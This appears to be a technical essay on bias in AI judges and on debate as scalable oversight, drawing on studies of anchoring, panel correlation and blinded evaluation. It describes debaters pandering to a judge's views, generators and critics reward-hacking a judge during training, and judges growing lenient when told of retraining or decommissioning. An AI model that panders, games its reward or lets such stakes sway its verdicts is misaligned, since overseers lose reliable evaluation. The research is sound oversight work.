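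A further analysis measured only the shift towards the corrupted records. When a random quarter of the records were wrong, that shift was 18.3 points if the judge saw the stored decisions and 2.9 if it saw only the facts. Omitting the decisions worked less well when the errors were concentrated in the cases most likely to be retrieved, and the facts still influence the judge. A developer who wants consistency can instead have the judge decide without precedents, then compare the result with similar past decisions and send mismatches to a person.

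### Grading many items in one conversation

A judge may also see its own verdicts on earlier items, because grading many items in one conversation costs less than starting a new one for each. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models to judge whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. The models judged the 63 items either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

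The earlier exchanges changed a model's most frequent answer in 15.3% of comparisons. Five exchanges had about as much effect as fifty. The effect was roughly twice as large for items on which the model's answers had varied without earlier exchanges.

Temkit concludes that a run of identical verdicts generally makes the next verdict more likely to match, and that the effect is stronger after a run of "no". Its evidence for the direction of the effect is inconsistent. By its own formula, the negative scores it reports after mostly "no" histories would mean that the models said "no" less often. In a separate test of two models on code review, mostly "yes" and mostly "no" histories both raised the probability of "yes".

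Yao and colleagues' findings suggest why the direction of the effect might be hard to establish. A history of rejections usually contains poor items. The rejections may encourage another rejection, while the contrast with the poor items makes the next one look better. They also had DeepSeek decide three clear-cut cases before each borderline one. Its approval rate for the borderline requests was 9.4 points lower after three cases that merited approval than after three that merited denial, but the interval (−26.8 to 5.4) included zero.

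Code review was the most affected of Temkit's three subjects, with changes in 29.3% of comparisons, but the least affected task in the experiment with previous scores. The difference may lie in the criteria, since a vague criterion leaves more room for influence, whatever the subject. Temkit asked whether code was "production-ready", and five human annotators agreed much less about which code was clearly good, clearly bad or borderline than they did about meals.

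Temkit recommends judging each item in a fresh context. Mixing good and bad items in one conversation is a weaker remedy, because even evenly split histories shifted the verdicts.

### Claimed majorities

Some prompts report what other people or judges think of an answer. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse of two answers. By the criterion they also used for model names, the sentence biased none of the five language models from 2026, one of the two from 2024, and five of the eight typed decision models.

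Newer judges are less steady when someone challenges a verdict they have already given. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on tasks such as detecting unsafe requests, toxic comments and AI-written text. After each verdict, a message told the judge that three independent reviewers disagreed. The judges immediately reversed 32.3% of their yes-or-no verdicts and moved 22.0% of their ratings on a five-point scale by at least two points. When the message simply expressed doubt, those figures were 14.0% and 0.5%. The researchers had chosen difficult items. On an ordinary sample for one task, the share of verdicts changed by the scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

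Depending on the scripted challenge, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label, so the challenges made the judges less accurate overall. These percentages don't mean that judges abandon correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. If 60% of a judge's yes-or-no verdicts were correct and it reversed some at random, 60% of the reversals would also be mistakes.

If the reviewers were real, it could be sensible for the judge to adopt their answer. Suppose that a judge and three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and all three reviewers disagree with the judge. The judge's verdict favours its answer by 4 to 1, but the reviewers' verdicts together favour the other answer by 64 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 against the judge. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, their three verdicts count as only one, and the odds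 are even. A judge usually can't check whether the reviewers exist, let alone whether their errors are independent.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The same calculation applies to panels of AI judges. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, statisticians estimate the number of effectively independent votes as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this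 above 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had kept their individual error patterns but made their errors independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that most people understood differently, but a separate test, in which judges chose the better of two answers, also gave an estimate of two effective votes.

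Repeated votes from one model add even less information. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 when they sampled a Qwen3 judge several times, and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. By the same formula, five votes from Qwen3 are equivalent to about 1.0 independent votes, and five from MiniMax to about 1.3 or 1.4. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

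These correlations arose even though no judge saw another's vote, and showing votes can increase them. In the earlier example, the two judges' errors are independent until the second judge gives the first score half the weight in its own. The correlation between their reported errors is then 0.71, which makes the two judges about as dependent as repeated samples from one MiniMax model.

Letting the second judge see the first score does less harm when the judges' errors are already correlated, because there is less independence to lose. With an initial correlation of 0.39, it raises the error variance of their average by 11%, from 0.695 to 0.771, compared with 25% when the errors start out independent.

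Direct evidence on sharing real votes is limited. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models that checked answers against a reference. The best blind jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. When judges exchanged verdicts and criticisms before voting, every group did worse than its strongest member alone.

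Hiding votes also preserves the information in the judges' disagreements. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among nine separate verdicts predicted which verdicts a judge would later change, and did so better than asking one judge the same question repeatedly. Developers can use split votes to decide which items need human review. If each judge sees the earlier votes, the panel may agree on the items that most need checking. Unanimous blind verdicts can still be wrong, as 9% were in Kohli's main test.

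### Knowing what a verdict will lead to

*Context Over Content* tested whether judges can ignore what will happen to a model after an evaluation, which has no bearing on whether its answer is safe. The study used 1,520 responses, including safe answers, refusals, clearly harmful answers and borderline ones. Three judges labelled each response "safe" or "unsafe" under four sets of instructions, producing 18,240 judgments. One set mentioned no consequences. The others said that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent decommissioning, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

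The effect was strongest for borderline responses. The table shows how often each judge labelled them "unsafe" in HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful help. Each figure is based on about 150 responses.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Decommissioning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
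| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

All three judges became more lenient in every condition. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, 9.8 points, which means it missed about three in ten of the borderline responses it would otherwise have flagged.

The average effect was much smaller. Across all four types of response in the two safety datasets, the detailed results average −2.2 points for retraining, −1.3 for decommissioning and −1.2 for deployment. The paper's summary table gives larger averages of −3.0, −2.6 and −3.0, which its detailed results don't support. Most of the leniency came from HarmBench. In WildGuard, the other safety dataset, the averages were −1.1 for retraining, −0.7 for decommissioning and +0.4 for deployment.

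The pattern doesn't fit the idea that judges were protecting other models. If they had been, the threat of decommissioning should have had the strongest effect, and the prospect of deploying an unsafe model to millions of people might have made them stricter. The instructions that mentioned no consequences were also much shorter, because the others added a paragraph marked as important context. That paragraph may have changed the verdicts regardless of its content. Adding an equally long, irrelevant paragraph to the shorter instructions would test this.

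The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. Similarly, the judges in the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues never mentioned the authorship labels that had changed their verdicts. But the search looked for particular words and phrases, so it would have missed other wordings. A count of zero is also surprising, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which are likely to appear in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. The search may not have processed the reasoning text correctly.

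The study did not test the leading commercial models, and no one seems to have independently replicated it. It is moderate evidence that mentioning a verdict's consequences can make some judges more lenient, but weak evidence about how much or why. Leaving the consequences out has no downside when the judge only has to apply a rubric.

A judge may still need information about how serious each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful response is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the judge should flag any response with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. The developer can put that threshold in the rubric, or ask the judge for a probability and apply the threshold afterwards. Neither method requires telling the judge what will happen to the model it is grading.

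## What a debate judge should and should not know

Unlike most AI judges, a debate judge needs to read the debaters' arguments for their answers, because those arguments are its main evidence. A developer who wants to blind a debate judge therefore has to leave the arguments visible and decide what to hide about the debaters, the procedure and the other judges.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI on questions that people can't check themselves. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making statements. A person reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The proposal depends on the claim that exposing a lie is easier than making one convincing. If that is true, both agents tell the truth as persuasively as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving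 and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. In most experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

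### Hiding evidence and hiding a source of bias

Debate experiments often withhold information from the judge for reasons unrelated to blinding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters could read and quote the text, but the judge had only limited access to it. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% of the time with human consultants. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge and found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges.

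The researchers hid the source text from the judge to simulate a future in which AI systems know more than their supervisors. Hiding it made the judge less accurate, and the researchers measured how much of that loss the debaters' arguments recovered. Blinding, by contrast, is meant to make the judge more accurate, so a developer who has the source text should give it to the judge, even though debate has succeeded with hidden texts.

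Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image understanding, where the judge was a weaker model but had no text hidden from it. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the text was hidden, but the results were mixed on the other tasks.

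*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies when debate helps a judge that can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score was macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, this score was 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in one. The other two pairings showed no effect.

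The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked claims much less often once the transcript included a critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. But the result suggests that a debate judge needs the task, the proposed answer and a way to test objections, such as running the input that supposedly breaks a program. It may not need a long exchange, because removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference.

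### The debaters' names

In many debate experiments, both debaters are copies of one model, so knowing the model's name couldn't help the judge choose between them. Names matter when different models debate, or when the judge is related to one of them.

The closest evidence comes from multi-agent debate, which has no judge. Several agents answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then take a majority vote. The standard prompt tells each agent which answer is its own and which came from a peer. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the probability that an agent that disagreed with a peer would switch to the peer's answer (conformity) or keep its own (obstinacy).

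An agent that usually switches is not necessarily biased, because it may have found the peer's answer more plausible all along. Choi and colleagues separate the two explanations with a model in which an agent gives each possible answer a weight α and chooses it with a probability proportional to that weight. Reading an answer adds *w* to its weight, and *w* may depend on whose answer it is. This gives

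conformity − obstinacy = [(α_peer − α_self) + (*w*_peer − *w*_self)] / total weight.

The α terms describe what the agent already believed, and the *w* terms describe the effect of knowing who gave each answer. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 2 on both answers, and reading its own adds 1 while reading its peer's adds 3. It switches to its peer's answer with probability 5/8 and keeps its own with probability 3/8, a gap of 0.25 that comes entirely from the labels.

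If the prompt doesn't reveal whose answer is whose, the two *w* terms should be equal and cancel out. The Identity Bias Coefficient is therefore the gap with labels minus the gap without them. A positive value means that labels push the agent toward its peer's answer, and a negative value means that they push it toward its own. The table shows the results on professional medical questions.

| Model | With labels: switches / stays | Without labels: switches / stays | Coefficient |
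|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% / 19.2% | 51.2% / 48.8% | 0.584 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% / 27.4% | 49.8% / 47.1% | 0.408 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% / 39.2% | 39.2% / 54.9% | 0.307 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% / 38.2% | 50.9% / 47.3% | 0.200 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% / 48.6% | 40.8% / 47.5% | −0.015 |

Across four sets of questions, the coefficient was positive in 18 of 20 cases, so deference was much more common than stubbornness. Removing the labels also helped Qwen2.5-32B keep its correct answers. On the medical questions, it became 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a peer's wrong one, but only 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer when its peer was right.

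Even without labels, Llama still favoured its own answer by about 16 points, perhaps because it recognised the text or found it familiar, as judges with self-preference may do. The coefficient may also measure the effect of position as well as identity, because the labelled prompt always put the agent's own answer first, whereas the anonymous prompt shuffled the answers.

Knowing an agent's identity could be useful if one agent is an expert. To test this, Choi and colleagues told some agents that they were doctors and others that they were general assistants. Removing the labels reduced the rate at which peers adopted the doctor's answers from 52.2% to 34.8%, and the assistant's from 64.3% to 42.9%. Both rates fell by a third, so anonymity didn't reduce the doctor's influence more than the assistant's. But the "doctor" was the same model with a different instruction, and was no more accurate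 than the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show what a group would lose by ignoring an agent that knows more than the rest. The comparison may also rest on very few disagreements, since the percentages would match 12 and 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor, and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant.

All of this concerns debaters revising their own answers. A judge isn't comparing its own answer with others, so it doesn't have the same reasons to defer or be stubborn. Nobody seems to have directly tested, in published work, how debate judges rule on the same transcript with and without the debaters' names, but the experiments on authorship labels make it plausible that a famous name would sway a close verdict. Calling the debaters A and B deprives the judge of little useful information when it can check their claims. If one debater has relevant expertise that the judge can't check, the developer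 can record a blind verdict first and then take the expertise into account.

### Whether a debater chose its side

The judge should know whether the developer let the consultant choose which answer to defend or assigned one by coin toss, because the same transcript can justify opposite verdicts in the two cases. The consultant's own choice may be good evidence that the answer is right, but a random assignment is not evidence. Suppose a consultant would choose correctly nine times out of ten, and the judge puts the odds at 3 to 1 against its answer based on the arguments alone. If the consultant chose the answer, the odds are still 3 to 1 that it is right, whereas if the answer was assigned at random, the odds are 3 to 1 that it is wrong.

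The rule also affects how debate compares with consultancy. Elasky and colleagues let their debaters take the side they believed in, because consultancy looks artificially weak when a consultant has to defend an answer it would reject. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tried letting the models choose which answer to defend, and wrong answers then convinced judges less often in debate than in consultancy.

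A judge that relies heavily on the consultant's choice will tend to approve whatever the consultant proposes, which makes it useless for catching the consultant's mistakes. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer whether or not the solution was correct.

Telling the judge which side a debater privately believes reveals more than explaining the rule does. If both debaters are copies of one model, this shows the judge the model's answer to the question. The judge may then defer to that answer instead of weighing the arguments.

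Judges may respond to a debater's beliefs even without being told about them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. The models won more debates when they defended their stated views. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those that contradicted a model's stated views as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether this effect of belief made the verdicts better or worse.

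### Who speaks last

In a sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the first and also gets the last word. The same 2025 study ran 290 sequential debates for each of six pairs of models. In five of the pairs, the second speaker won far more often than expected by chance.

The design may exaggerate the second speaker's advantage. One debater chose its side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with its views, and it often switched sides to suit that judge, leaving the other side to its opponent. The real judge had no instructions to hold those views and tended to favour the same side of a question whoever argued it. If the debater that chose also spoke first, the second speaker may often have had the side the judge already preferred.

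In a sequential debate, the developer can't hide or reverse the speaking order, because the second speaker's replies refer to the first speaker's points. The developer can instead run a simultaneous debate, in which both sides write each turn without seeing what the other is writing. The order on the page is then arbitrary, so the developer can show the judge the transcript in both orders.

### What the judge already believes

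A developer can't hide a judge's own opinion from the judge, but can record it before the debate and see whether the arguments change it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. All the participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, first alone and then after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

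| Judges | Debate: before → after | Consultancy: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate, mainly because judges gave up correct answers. This happened in 22.9% of that group's consultancy sessions and 8.6% of its debates.

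In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges gave in to a consultant who disagreed with them in about 60% of sessions where the two disagreed. When the consultant was right, 74.7% of judges adopted its answer, but so did 50.7% when it was wrong. Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges often resisted a disagreeing consultant, but these results point more towards judges giving in too easily. An opponent seems to have protected judges more from the consultant's influence than from their own beliefs.

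*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a larger study by Carro, Mester and colleagues, tested debate on subjects that most people know little about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. About half of the judges began with a correct general belief about the topic, and half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns each, without knowing the judge's belief. The study analysed 507 decisions by people under five arrangements.

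In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). In consultancy, it did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). When judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one, their accuracy of 58.4% was not significantly better than chance.

The rise of 16 points, which matches an increase from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 judges, is encouraging but probably overstates what debate achieved. If the group's low start was partly bad luck, the score would have moved back towards 50% even if the judges had merely guessed again. The final score of 57.6% is not clearly above 50% in a sample of that size, and its nine-point lead over the final score for consultancy could also easily be chance. Rahman and colleagues ran more sessions, with similar starting points, so their results are better evidence that debate beats consultancy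 for human judges.

The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows accuracy for six judges with no instructions about what to believe.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
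| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Gemma, the smallest of these models, did no better than chance after reading the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost about eight points after a consultancy. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Most of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so a debate gave them little new evidence but did present a well-argued case for the wrong answer.

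The researchers also gave AI judges a true or false general belief in their instructions. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false belief and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% with the false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result when they gave AI judges human-like personas. Those judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

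Unlike a person, an AI judge need not remember its opinion from before the debate, because the developer can collect that opinion in one session and the verdict in another. Kumaran and colleagues found that models stick to a visible first answer. When advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see the first one and 85.0% if it couldn't.

A judge that sees the first answer may therefore fail to respond to the debate, and a judge that doesn't see it may respond too much to criticism. Overreaction should be a smaller risk in a debate than in that experiment, because the judge reads a case for each side. Hiding the first answer from the judge is a reasonable default, and the developer can still compare it with the judge's answer after the debate.

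### Voting and deliberation

The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also compared panels that voted with panels that discussed the question. Human judges' highest accuracy came from confidence-weighted voting, which weights each vote by the judge's stated confidence. Group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, compared with a rise from 43.1% to 62.5% with equal votes. Both improvements were statistically significant, but weighting the votes changed the final result by only about two groups out of 72.

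In another condition, two to four people discussed the question for up to ten minutes after reading the debate. Individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, so the discussion did not improve it. The researchers calculated the votes by regrouping people from the other conditions. Equal votes were 62.5% accurate, almost the same as individuals in the discussion groups before they talked, so these results do not show that voting is much better than discussion.

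The AI panels show more clearly that shared votes can do harm. The researchers built panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges. The true belief had a majority of one in half the panels, and the false belief had it in the other half. This design almost guaranteed accuracy near 50%, so changes in accuracy matter more than its level. When the judges had to reach a consensus, group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. It fell the most in panels where most judges began with the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Final accuracy was 53.8% with separate voting and 55.3% with weighted voting.

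Conformity explains much of the fall. When judges had to reach consensus, those in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, and those in the majority 5.1%. Without that requirement, the figures were 25.1% and 8.2%. In three-judge panels that did not have to reach consensus, minority judges with the true belief gave in more often than those with the false belief (25.8% compared with 17.7%), even though they had reported more confidence.

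In panels of seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell slightly from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In the mixed panels, minority judges changed their minds more often when they held the false belief. This is the best evidence here for letting judges read one another's reasoning. But the mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, and the study didn't test having their judges vote separately, which might have worked as well or better.

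A developer can get the benefits of both separate judging and discussion by recording every judge's verdict and confidence before any discussion. That way, seeing another judge's score can't anchor these first verdicts. If the discussion changes the result, the developer can check a sample of the changes against known answers.

### What the debaters know about the judge

A debater who knows the judge's opinions can argue for what the judge wants to hear. In the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, each model read a description of the judge and then chose which side of a subjective question to defend. For example, a model that put duty above retribution faced a judge described as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models frequently abandoned their own view for one that suited the judge, but they seldom did so when they had no description of the judge.

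Having an opponent did not reliably prevent this. GPT-4o and o3 switched sides more often when they expected a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so more often in consultancy. The experiment shows what debaters try to do but not whether it works, because the real judge had instructions to be objective and didn't adopt the opinions in the description.

This pandering undermines the case for treating a consultant's freely chosen side as evidence. If the consultant picks the answer the judge already favours, its choice gives the judge no new information. The judge may still take the choice as independent confirmation and become more confident in a mistake.

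However, some knowledge of the judge is useful to debaters. A debater that knows the judge has never studied statistics can explain what a confidence interval is. The developer can describe the judge's expertise and leave out its opinions, its first answer and any group it belongs to. This is harder when the judge can ask questions, because they may reveal what it believes. A judge that asks only one side for evidence has probably shown both debaters which way it is leaning. The developer can reduce this risk by having the judge put the same questions to both sides.

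Rhetoric alone can sway human judges, and hiding identities cannot prevent this. In an experiment by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rhetoric moved judges by 8.6 percentage points.

### When the verdict trains the debaters

Debaters can also learn a judge's weaknesses even if no one describes the judge to them. If verdicts serve as rewards, training reinforces whatever persuades that judge. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's errors to raise its reward while its work gets worse.

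In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The same model played a generator, which solved the problem, and a critic, which looked for faults. The judge saw the problem, the generator's written solution and the critic's comments, but not the private reasoning of either player or the correct answer. It voted eight times independently. If six votes favoured the generator, the generator received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

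When the researchers trained the generator without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its solutions became less accurate, and the judge's verdicts stopped reflecting whether those solutions were correct. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

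The two-point gain matters less than accuracy staying near its peak, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. Slower training may explain some of this stability, since the debate runs had a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch for solving problems, but it wouldn't easily explain the higher peak.

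The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer comments and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit comments to 150 words. They also cite separate work by Wells and colleagues in which critics learned to win with spurious objections.

Hiding names or votes would not have prevented either failure, because the misleading material was in the arguments themselves. The 150-word limit did help, but it also restricts what the judge can learn, since a critic may need more space to explain a subtle error in a proof.

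## Setting up a blinded evaluation and checking that it is blind

Suppose a team wants to rank five coding agents on 200 programming tasks, so it has 1,000 programs to grade. Its judge is a language model that also powers one of the agents. The judge scores each program from 1 to 10 and accepts or rejects it. A model that powers none of the agents would be a better judge, but the team may not have one that is capable enough.

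Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had the same problem on a larger scale in *K-Bench*. They ran nine models on 178 requests that users had sent to their company's research assistant. Three AI judges scored all 1,602 runs, and two of the judges were also competitors.

### Preparing what the judge sees

The team should first list every field in the judge's prompt, including any that its software adds automatically, then decide what to do with each.

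| Field | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and constraints | Show | The judge needs them to tell whether the program does what the user wanted |
| Code | Show, without signatures | A comment may name the assistant that wrote it |
| Test output | Show the raw log | It is direct evidence of whether the program works |
| File and folder names | Replace with codes | Software often names a folder after the model |
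| Token counts and cost | Remove | Prices can identify the vendor |
| Attempt number and earlier scores | Remove | They can anchor the new score |
| The agent's explanation | Hold back until the judge has scored the code | It may inform the judge or merely persuade it |
| What will happen to the agents | Remove | It has no bearing on the code |

Brueckner and colleagues removed the names of models and vendors from the agents' text and withheld the cost per token. They also replaced folder names with codes computed from a secret key. The judges could run commands, so if the codes had been ordinary hashes (fixed-length codes computed from a text without a key), a judge could have hashed each model's name and looked for a match.

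Removing names can damage the work. If the task is to write a program that calls Claude, deleting "Claude" from the code will break it. The team should rerun the tests on the edited code, keep any name the program needs, and analyse the items with kept names separately. Rewriting the code in a neutral style hides more but is more likely to change its quality.

The list that links codes to agents should be kept where the judge can't read it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, enforced this with software that gave the judges only code names for the models under test and stopped those models from reading the judges' files. Brueckner and colleagues also hashed every run's files before and after judging, which confirmed that no judge had altered them.

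If the judge compares programs in pairs, the team should randomise their order and repeat each comparison with the order swapped. Lukassen and colleagues found that all eight of their typed decision models had a position bias, despite a prompt instruction to ignore the order. Averaging a model's probabilities over both orders removes this bias by construction. Doing so doubled the cost and changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 percentage points.

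Each program or pair should get a fresh context, so the judge doesn't see its own earlier verdicts. The team's software saves the score, the verdict, the judge's reasons and the exact prompt before anyone looks up the authors.

### Revealing information in stages

Some of the withheld information may turn out to be relevant. Forensic scientists have a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner eventually has to see the suspect's print, but seeing it too early can influence which features the examiner finds in a smudged print from the crime scene. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed a procedure for this called linear sequential unmasking.

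*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes a procedure in which an examiner first analyses the crime-scene print alone and records its distinctive features, and only then sees the suspect's print. The procedure limits how far the examiner may revise the first analysis and requires them to document every change.

An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence and puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should study the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

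In the best-known case behind these reforms, the FBI used a fingerprint to wrongly link Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. According to an account quoted in *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because an official investigation had found circular reasoning in the case.

There is good evidence of the bias that staged disclosure is meant to reduce. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought a face looked more like the culprit's when told that software had rated the two as more similar, although the ratings were random. These studies don't test whether staged disclosure leads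 to more correct identifications. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it is also unclear how investigators could apply the expanded procedure there.

Staged disclosure is easier with an AI judge, because the team controls the whole prompt. In the running example, the judge first scores the code using the request and the test output. The team then reveals the agent's explanation. Suppose the judge gave a program a score of 5 because it avoided a standard function, and the agent explains that the user's version of the library lacks that function. The judge may then raise the score to 7. The team should log both scores, the claim that prompted the change, and whether anyone has checked that claim.

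The author's name should come last, if at all, since the team can combine an agent's track record with the blind score itself.

If the judge scores a program before and after reading the explanation in the same session, it can see its first score and may be less likely to change it. Using a second session that includes the explanation from the start avoids this, but the judge then can't explain why its score differs from the first, which it hasn't seen. The team can try both methods on a sample of programs with known faults.

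### Asking the judge to guess the author

After saving the score, the team can ask the judge whether its own model or another one wrote the program. The question shouldn't appear in the scoring prompt because it would draw the judge's attention to authorship. Medical researchers use similar questions to check whether patients or assessors have worked out who received which treatment. But most randomised trials never measure whether blinding worked, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*.

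Bang's blinding index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, summarises the guesses within one group:

index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers, including "don't know".

The index is 1 if every guess is right, 0 if there are as many right guesses as wrong ones, and −1 if every guess is wrong. If the judge examines 100 of its own model's programs and guesses right 60 times, guesses wrong 30 times and answers "don't know" 10 times, the index is (60 − 30)/100 = 0.30, with a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.48.

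*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) lists 0.2 and 0.3 as cutoffs for successful blinding but describes them as ad hoc. It recommends paying more attention to the estimate and its interval. Here, the interval contains both cutoffs.

The index for one group can also mislead, so the team needs guesses about the other agents' programs too. The following invented results show why:

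| Judge | Own model's programs: right / wrong / don't know | Index | Other agents' programs: right / wrong / don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises its own work | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.30 | 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.50 |
| Claims most programs as its own | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.30 | 30 / 60 / 10 | −0.30 |

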